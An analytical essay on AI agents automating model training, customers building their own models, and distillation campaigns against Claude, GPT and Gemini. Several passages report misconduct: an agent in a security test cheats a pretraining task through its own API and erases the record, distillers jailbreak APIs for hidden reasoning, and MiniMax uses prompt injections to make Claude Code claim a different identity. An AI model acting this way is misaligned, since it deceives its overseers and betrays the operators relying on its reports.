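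Someone has to monitor a long training run after it starts. Some agents stopped before their 12 hours were up, a short time compared with the 45 days of Olmo 3's pretraining. In extra trials of the fourth task, Zhou and colleagues had Opus 5.5 reason less before each action, and it ended its sessions after 3.8 to 10.9 hours, although its instructions told it to use all the time. GPT-6.1 Sol once misread the clock and stopped after 7.5 hours.

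Anthropic gives a more encouraging example from its own clusters. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic estimates this would normally take. This is a single success that the company chose to report, but it happened on a real cluster, and diagnosing crashes is a large part of what people do during a long training run.

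### Turning a base model into an assistant

In the third Singularity-Bench task, each agent had 12 hours to make a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model better at programming, using only reinforcement learning. The model initially solved 38.4% of the test tasks, and a published recipe for Miles, an open-source training system, raised this to 53.9%. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5 came so close to that score that the differences could be due to chance. None of the open-weight agents improved the model by more than chance could explain. Some made mistakes that an experienced engineer would know to check for, either changing the weights by amounts so small that rounding erased them or failing to save part of what they had trained.

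PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in 2026, leaves more of the process to the agent. An agent gets a small base model, one chip, ten hours and a benchmark on which to raise the model's score. The overall result covers four base models and seven benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, health and programming. Each benchmark has a weight proportional to

1 / (score of the official assistant − score of the base model)

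so a benchmark counts for more if the model's own maker gained little on it. On this scale the untouched base models score 7.53, and the assistants that their makers built from them score 51.14.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 23.21 for GPT-5.4 working in Codex, 36% of the way from the base models to the official assistants. Giving the same agent procedures and scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records raised its score to 26.94, or 45% of the way. Part of the remaining gap is due to resources, since training the official assistants took far more than ten hours on one chip. GPT-5.4 is also older than the models in Singularity-Bench.

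The procedures helped a weaker model even more. They raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working in an open-source harness called OpenCode, from 12.13 to 19.58. GPT-5.4 scored 19.71 in the same harness without them. The human expertise that Yu and colleagues had written down made up for almost all of the difference between the two models. A company with experienced engineers and an open-weight model may therefore lose less than it seems if a frontier provider refuses to help.

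Each PostTrainBench run has a single target, but an assistant has to be good at many things. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. Each agent searched a public website for training data, saw test results after each of five rounds, and revised its choices. The final scores came from questions the agent never saw.

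Claude Code with Opus 5 did best. It raised scores by an average of 2.3 points (9.2%) across three base models, counting the round that scored best on the visible tests for each. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and an agent using a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. Opus 5's largest gain was in medicine, from 23.65 to 38.46, on a base model that often failed to end its answers. By Opus 5's last round, mathematics scores had fallen on all three base models. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the agent kept working after its best round.

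An agent can also use distillation. In a security test, Zhou and colleagues told an agent to cheat at the pretraining task by generating text through its own API connection, training the model on it and then erasing the record. The agent succeeded until they blocked the method.

### From a 12-hour run to a frontier run

The pretraining run that Opus 5.5 carried out in Singularity-Bench took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Pretraining Olmo 3's largest model took about 10²⁴, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶. A run at that limit would be about 800,000 times as large as Opus 5.5's. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, since Kaplan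 said only "most".

Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. A better algorithm lets a rival build the same model with fewer chips, but finding one also takes chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Large training runs also have problems that don't occur in small ones. Patel and Han say that as models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory and network capacity run out, and everything slows down. They argue that better model designs have helped mainly by removing these obstacles, a benefit their own small experiments could not measure. They also suspect that choosing data carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. An agent's skill at choosing data for a 1-billion-parameter model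 may therefore be less useful on a frontier project, where a rival would most need help with problems that nobody can practise solving on four chips.

Some of the knowledge is secret too. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic, at least, believes that its competitors lack useful knowledge, even though they can all pay to use Claude. A model can help them rediscover that knowledge through experiments, but these again require chips.

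Anthropic has also tested how well Claude models judge what to try next in research. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked several models what they would have done at that point. A separate Claude, which could see how things turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the colleague's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Because the test included only moments when the human had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, but it does show that Claude's judgement is improving.

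Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the performance gap between the two models was closed. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% with about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

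### Models that help to build their successors

AI laboratories have more chips, data and experience than a typical rival, so their own use of agents suggests how much agents can help when other resources are plentiful. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People still decide which problems to work on.

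METR tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic has enormous clusters, and a company with a few hundred chips might hit a bottleneck immediately.

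The 80% is open to dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power for training did not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power for experiments. He uses a simple model of research:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The company then has a good reason to buy more chips too, because there are more ideas to test on each one. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the effect of these extra chips is counted. The exponents are assumptions, but he says his conclusion does not depend on this exact equation.

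Some people expect models to take over the whole job of training new models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that there is a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Others suspect that such predictions are marketing. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. The companies have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, but the results of Singularity-Bench, which come mostly from university researchers, support the companies' claims, at least for small projects.

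Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced an experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He presents this as a first small step towards a speed limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds two weeks so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. The delay is also too short to help competitors much, because Anthropic can start using a new model in its own research two weeks after training it, whether or not customers have it yet.

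### What a rival saves

How much money AI help with development saves depends on the size of the model. Olmo 3's chips cost $2.75 million. If, for illustration, its roughly 60 authors had each worked on it for half a year at $200,000 a year, their salaries would have come to $6 million, more than twice as much. On a project of this size, agents that did most of the engineering would reduce the larger of these two costs, and their API charges would be small. In Singularity-Bench, the API charges for Opus 5.5's pretraining run were lower than the chips would have cost at $2 an hour.

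Chips matter far more for a frontier model. At the speed of Singularity-Bench's reference run, 10²⁶ operations would take 20 million chip-hours, and at the speed of Opus 5.5's code they would take 40 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a low price for chips this new, one run would cost $40 million to $80 million. If that were 10% of the research computing, roughly the share that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, the total would be $400 million to $800 million. A follower can skip some of the experiments but still has to pay for the final run. The faster code saves $40 million in this example, but it is the free human-written software, so a rival can get that saving without any help from a frontier model.

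Extra research labour can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. In Tadepalli's equation, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power for experiments needs about 6.6 times the leader's research labour to progress as fast. Agents might supply that much, but the leader can use the same agents or better ones. Renting agents therefore helps a company more against rivals that lack them than against the provider that sells them.

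Agents can already do much of the programming, tuning and debugging on a small project, and a frontier provider's agents do it more reliably than open-weight ones. A rival can therefore spend less on hiring specialists and get a first model working sooner. It still needs chips, data that others don't have, and people who can tell which experiments are worth running at scale. A large software company may already have all three, and its lack of a training team was one of the better reasons to keep paying for a provider's model.

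## Large customers that began training their own models

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, for years paid to run its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 it released its own model. Cursor, which makes a program for developers to work with coding agents, released its first model in October 2025, and the publisher Thomson Reuters spent two years developing its own. All three companies adapted open-weight models that others had pretrained, and each can now use its own model instead of a frontier model for part of its work.

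### Harvey

Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Constantin (2026), *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. Harvey was then spending about $1.50 on direct costs for every dollar it earned. An update to its agents in March had made customers use them far more, and its token use rose twentyfold during the year. OpenAI and Anthropic charge businesses for this usage on top of subscription fees. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* puts Harvey's revenue at more than $350 million a year. If revenue was already near that level in June, direct costs were running at about $525 million a year, though some of that went on things other than models.

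Harvey built its own model, Tenet, from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. It worked with Fireworks AI, which rents out training systems. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 practice tasks. Each has a short request like one from a law firm partner, a file of documents with the legal issues scattered among them, and a checklist of about 50 points that good work should cover. Tenet attempted each task eight times, another Kimi model marked the attempts against the checklist, and training made the better attempts more likely. Harvey kept the cost down with a method called LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

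The training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $430,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or about $1.1 million at $5, which may be a more realistic rate for chips this new.

Fireworks AI reports that Tenet met every point on the checklist in 19.7% of test tasks, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. The cost per task was similar, at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3. On another company's test of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3 scored 58.8%. Over half of that gain may have come from the software around the model, because the original Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in Harvey's own software. Anthropic pointed out in a slide at an investor forum that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest work.

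Harvey's gross margin turned positive after it released Tenet and made other changes to how it uses AI. Tenet may not be the main reason, since Harvey called the release a research preview and said the company still needed more computing power to bring the research into production.

There is no evidence that Harvey distilled a frontier provider's model. Harvey says it used no customer data. It trained its model on public legal documents, work by lawyers it had hired, and synthetic data, but it does not identify the model that generated the synthetic data.

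### Cursor

Cursor began by reselling other companies' models inside its code editor. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $2.6 billion by June 2026. But its suppliers were also competing with it, and a reseller that pays Anthropic for every token will struggle to beat Anthropic on price. The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness* quotes an executive at the drug company Sanofi who might leave Cursor because he gets a better deal on Claude Code.

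When Cursor released its first model, Composer, in October 2025, one of its researchers avoided saying whether it was an adapted open-weight model (Willison, 2025). The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the next major version's base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The team chose it after comparing several candidates on coding knowledge, running speed and how well they predicted Cursor's own source code.

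The team then trained Kimi K2.5 in two stages. The first was continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction, on mostly code. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, more of this training led to better results after reinforcement learning. The second stage was reinforcement learning on programming tasks in close copies of the real product, so the model practised with the same tools its users would give it.

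| | Cursor's own test | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 came close to the frontier models of early 2026 on all three tests. Its biggest gain over Kimi K2.5 was on the test Cursor made from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Moonshot reports 73.0 for the original Kimi K2.5, which would mean Composer 2 barely improved on it. Cursor therefore seems to have made a model that is much better at its customers' work but only somewhat better at programming in general.

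Composer 2.5 followed in May with the same base and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Build Fast with AI describes a chart in which Cursor attributes 85% of the model's training computation to its own work and 15% to Moonshot's. By those figures, Cursor used more than five times as much computation to adapt the base model as Moonshot used to train it. Adapting an open-weight model can therefore range from two months on 150 chips to a very large project.

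In April, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Cursor wrote that its training had been "bottlenecked by compute", meaning that it needed more chips than it could get. SpaceX later bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, according to Fortune (2026). Cursor (2026) said the sale closed on 14 August.

The partnership also gave Cursor a way to pretrain from scratch. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it and SpaceX's AI division were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the computation. In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch on more than 100,000 chips and due within weeks, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026).

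Grok 4.5 came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it a joint product of the two companies but doesn't say whether it is the model Truell described or who did the pretraining. Some developers guessed that both companies would use one base model and each do its own reinforcement learning. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on a broad index of model ability, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. So Cursor got as far as continued pretraining on its own, but it helped build a model near the frontier using a frontier laboratory's chips.

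The evidence of distillation in this case concerns Cursor's new owner. According to Techzine, Musk acknowledged under oath in 2026 that xAI had trained models on OpenAI data in breach of OpenAI's terms. Whether Cursor's data was also used for distillation is an open question. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of developers working with agents, which Cursor's customers can run on Claude or GPT. If the records include those models' answers, training on them was a form of distillation. Cursor did not say in its announcement whether it had removed those answers.

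### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters trained its own model for its legal assistant, CoCounsel. It first tried commercial models and light fine-tuning, which improved performance on the target tasks but made the models worse at others. It then took a Qwen model, continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens drawn partly from the company's legal and news archives, and post-trained it. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, while the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, including staff and infrastructure. About 30 scientists and engineers did the core work, and the company could also call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. The finished model handles 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's model use, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts. Claude, GPT, Gemini and some smaller models handle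 the rest.

### When building pays

Suppose a company pays a provider B dollars a year, and a model of its own could take over a share s of that work. Running its own model costs a fraction r of what the provider charges for the same work. The model stays useful for L years, and building it costs F. The company saves money if

B × s × (1 − r) × L > F

B × s is the part of the bill that the new model replaces, and (1 − r) is the fraction of that part the company keeps after paying to run the model. With invented figures of B = $300 million a year, s = 0.6, r = 0.3 and L = 0.75, the saving is $94.5 million. A company with a $20 million bill and the same other figures saves $6.3 million. If building the model costs $40 million, as it did for Thomson Reuters, the saving covers that cost only when the bill is above about $127 million a year, so the first company should build but the second should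 not.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing about the invented company with the $300 million bill.

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| None | $94.5 million |
| The model is useful for two months instead of nine | $21 million |
| An unmodified open-weight model could already do two thirds of the work in question | $31.5 million |
| The provider's price for the same quality falls tenfold a year | $26 million |

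The share s varies widely between companies. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, sends 80% of its customers' queries to its own models, according to Constantin. Thomson Reuters' share is 10%. At that share, a company would need a bill of about $760 million to recover $40 million in nine months, so Thomson Reuters probably had other reasons to train its own model. Lorica mentions legal specialisation and control.

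The assumed running cost is plausible, though it may be too high. Harvey trained a smaller model to search a law firm's past work, and reports that the model competes with leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost per query. Cursor charges customers $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5, or $15 for the faster default version, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Cursor's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges.

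But a company can get most of this saving without training anything. Pinterest and AT&T did so by switching work to open-weight models. Pinterest now pays $8 for work that used to cost it $100 on a closed model, and AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% with a 2% drop in quality, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. A company should therefore compare the cost of training with only the value of the extra work that training makes possible. Tenet, for example, costs slightly more per task than Kimi K3, so its low price comes from Kimi K3, and Harvey's training let it complete more tasks. In the third row of the table, the extra work is worth $31.5 million, so spending $40 million to get it would be a mistake.

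A model's useful life, L, is hard to predict. Harvey had a specialised legal model before Tenet, but by 2025 general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were beating it on Harvey's own benchmark. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) says this pushed the company to stop presenting a specialised model as its advantage. Composer 2.5 replaced Composer 2 after about two months.

Falling API prices also shorten a home-built model's useful life. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, says that a given level of capability gets about ten times cheaper every year. If the amount of work and the cost of running the home-built model stay the same, the provider's price falls below that cost after a little over six months. By then the invented company has saved $26 million and should go back to the API. This is a pessimistic case, because running costs also fall and customers often move to newer,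 more expensive models. Harvey's bill rose enormously in 2026, even though prices for a fixed level of capability were presumably falling.

A company that replaces its model can still use the practice tasks, tests and training software for the next version. If most of the $40 million pays for things like these, the company can spread the cost over several models, and a calculation based on one model's lifetime makes building look worse than it is. C3 AI, which sells software to large companies, has repeated its training process on five successive generations of base model.

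Cheaper engineering lowers F. If agents could do half of a $40 million project for very little, the smallest bill that justifies building a model would fall from $127 million to about $63 million. Many more companies have bills of that size. Cursor says that large groups of agents built the training environments for Grok 4.5, and that some of these would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Cursor is promoting its own product, but its claim is consistent with what agents can do in controlled tests. The chief executive of Ramp, a finance startup now considering training for the first time, said that the idea "made absolutely no sense a year ago".

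### Whether a provider helps its customers leave

A provider that sells engineering help may be working against its own interests. The argument runs:

1. A customer with a big enough bill would save money by moving some of its work to its own model, if it could build one cheaply enough.
2. Much of the cost of building one is the time of engineers and researchers.
3. A frontier provider's agents can do part of that work for a small fee.
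4. The provider's fee for this help is much smaller than the income it loses when the customer moves its work.

If all four are true, the provider makes it cheaper for its highest-paying customers to leave. In the invented example, the customer might spend $5 million on agents while building its own model, and then take away $180 million a year of business. Even if only half of that had been profit, the provider would lose $90 million a year in profit after gaining at most $5 million.

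Chips, rather than engineers, account for most of the cost of pretraining a frontier model. Grok 4.5 took tens of thousands of chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The last section's rough estimate for a frontier project, $400 million to $800 million, is far more than the $300 million customer could save in nine months, and free engineering would not change its decision. Cursor had strong engineers and still needed SpaceX's chips.

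The objection is much weaker for a company adapting an open-weight model. Thomson Reuters' final training run was about 1% of what it spent. Earlier experiments used chips too, but a project with 30 specialists over two years must have spent a large part of its budget on people. This creates a problem for a provider that wants to keep its customers by refusing to help. Harvey did no pretraining and rented its training system, so refusing to help only with the subjects that worry Anthropic most, such as pretraining pipelines, would hardly have slowed it down.

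If Anthropic refuses to help, customers can use OpenAI's agents or an open-weight model instead. Harvey worked with at least four specialist companies on its models, and Reddit used an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and the systems for training them further. Cursor says it used its own previous model to speed up work on Grok 4.5. A single provider's refusal therefore protects its income only if its agents are much better than everyone else's, which is also when refusing loses it the most revenue from selling them.

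A lower price may work better. If the provider cuts its price for the work in question by a fraction d, the customer's annual saving from leaving falls to B × s × (1 − d − r). The customer has no financial reason to leave once

d ≥ 1 − r − F / (B × s × L)

If building a model costs the hypothetical customer $40 million, the provider must offer a discount of about 40% to keep it. The provider would still receive $107 million a year for work it would otherwise lose. If engineering help lowers the building cost to $20 million, the necessary discount rises to 55%, which costs the provider another $27 million a year. That $27 million is a rough estimate of what the provider loses by selling the help to a customer with a credible plan to leave.

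Some customers do negotiate discounts. One consulting firm had paid Cursor about $200,000 for a year, received a renewal offer of about $1.5 million for the same usage, and bargained it down to $250,000. But other customers will ask for the same terms, including those that were never going to build their own model. A provider also can't keep charging less than it spends to run the model.

Large customers that trained their own models have also only partly moved away from frontier providers so far. Thomson Reuters still buys from them for most of CoCounsel's work, and Harvey still uses Opus. A customer whose own model handles routine work can afford to offer more AI features, some of which will need a frontier model. The argument is therefore right about the incentive for companies that adapt open-weight models, but it is a weak reason for a ban. Refusing help would annoy many customers in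 order to delay a few, who could get help elsewhere.

### The opposite fear

Customers have their own reason to distrust the arrangement, because a provider that serves a whole industry could learn how the work is done and then sell the finished service itself. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), an article on the legal and policy site Lawfare, describes how this might happen. AI companies currently promise not to train on what business customers send them, but Dinneen and Vagle expect the temptation to weaken or evade that promise to grow with the companies' market power. Training on customers' information would improve the providers' models and widen their lead over open-weight ones. Customers would then depend even more on the providers, which would also have gained the expertise to compete with them.

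The second step is the weak point, because a provider caught breaking its promise would lose many of its customers at once. Semafor points out that the providers' business terms rule this step out, but adds that the providers earlier trained on internet content without asking permission. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing startup Antithesis, told Semafor that companies feel uncomfortable sending their intellectual property to "somebody who might be trying to replace you". He also said he was not scared of Anthropic and was enjoying Fable 5.

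A provider can compete with its customers without reading their data, because it can see from their bills which uses of its model are growing. Cursor's success showed that developers would pay for coding agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI now both sell their own. Tech Brew, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's leaders have told investors they expect future products to replace software from companies such as Salesforce and Adobe.

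A provider can also cut off a customer's access to its models. Anthropic restricted the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would withhold its next model, Astra. OpenAI said this was because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Anthropic did not restrict Cursor's access as it had Windsurf's. IDC (2026) suggests that this is because Anthropic wants to keep its access to SpaceX's computing power.

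According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the cut-off hurt Cursor less than it would have a few months earlier because Cursor now had Grok 4.5. Building a model is partly insurance against being cut off by a supplier, and the break-even condition does not include that benefit. A company might reasonably build a model that fails that condition if losing its supplier would stop the business.

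When a provider restricts what customers may build, they have another reason to want a model nobody can take away. Each customer that builds one then gives the provider more reason to treat large customers as future rivals. In *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, developers told Palazzolo that they had built products on closed models such as Fable 5, which was withdrawn soon after its release. Open weights attracted them because a downloaded model keeps working.

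## The campaigns to extract Claude, GPT and Gemini, and the US government's response

Harvey's Tenet and Cursor's Composer 2 both started from Moonshot's Kimi models. According to the US government, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the base model for Tenet, partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to build a competing model. The government accuses five other Chinese companies of similar distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

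### Three companies and 16 million exchanges

Anthropic published its first figures on these campaigns in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of these, but it used Claude in several ways. In some prompts, it asked Claude to look at a finished answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Claude invents this reasoning trace afterwards, and the real one stays hidden. An invented trace may still be useful, since the s1 experiment showed that students learn even from traces that end in wrong answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. A student trained this way learns from Claude's judgements rather than its text. In other prompts,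 DeepSeek asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian government in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude about coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

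MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at coding agents and the use of software tools. Anthropic discovered this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The prompts are better evidence of extraction than this switch, because many honest customers also move to a better model on the day it comes out. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One request like this looks harmless, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

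Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies used resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts Anthropic counted averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged thousands of exchanges each.

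Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing with the company's public product plans. Metadata that leads to a named employee is strong evidence if Anthropic read it correctly, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies, and it used the disclosure to argue for keeping export controls on AI chips.

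### OpenAI, Google and a larger campaign by Alibaba

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking hidden reasoning traces by jailbreaking the API (tricking a model into breaking its own rules). Interconnects suggests that Google hid Gemini's traces soon afterwards because it feared the same thing. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used knowledge distilled from OpenAI's models.

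OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026. Wildeford and Bearman write that OpenAI described attempts by Chinese companies to use ChatGPT to help recreate a whole training pipeline. Google reported an attack on Gemini the same month. Lawfare puts the attack at 100,000 queries, fewer than even DeepSeek sent to Claude.

The largest campaign with a published count came later, between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, repeats these figures. The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account.

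This campaign began two months after Anthropic described its improved detection and stricter checks on new accounts. Those measures evidently didn't keep Alibaba out, although they may have helped Anthropic notice the traffic. SCSP stresses that all these counts come from the provider, that nobody has verified them independently, and that they are lower bounds covering different periods.

### The advisory of September 2026

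The US government made its own accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published by the NSA (its electronic intelligence agency), CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies say that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, not just a supplement.

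| Company | Model it improved | Some of the teachers named | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and K3 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, images |
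| MiniMax | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and agents |
| Z.ai | Not given here | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, was the most recent addition to the list. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from the two models in the table in mid-2026 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

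The agencies say MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve code for the company's own software. MiniMax was building a competing model, but this use looks like that of Claude Code's ordinary customers. Some of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic counted may therefore have come from engineers at work rather than from data collection. The agencies don't say which software MiniMax worked on or how much time it saved.

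MiniMax also used prompt injections (instructions planted in the text that a model reads) to try to make Claude Code identify as a MiniMax product. The agencies don't explain why, but MiniMax may have wanted training records in which the assistant already used the right name, since a model trained on Claude's answers may otherwise introduce itself as Claude.

The agencies recommend three things to American AI companies:

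1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by comparing what an account pays with how much it uses.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because each company sees only part of a campaign.

The agencies also write that the Chinese government is "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness would be a much weaker charge than sponsorship. The advisory only partly counts as independent confirmation, because parts of it repeat what providers had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

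### Teachers younger than their students

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models", including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Both releases also came after the period the agencies give for the extraction, late 2024 to mid-2025.

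Of the other ten models, six came out after R1: three more Claude models, two previews of Gemini 2.5, and Grok 4. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before it. The remaining two are listed as "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI has not used, though it has sold models with similar names. The list omits OpenAI's o1, which was the company's reasoning model at the time and the obvious source for the traces that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking.

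The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 until December 2025, so a late version of V3 could have been trained on outputs from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even the updated R1 could not. MiniMax's entry has the same problem, because M2 came out in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. Moonshot's list names one Google image model twice, by its official name and by its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

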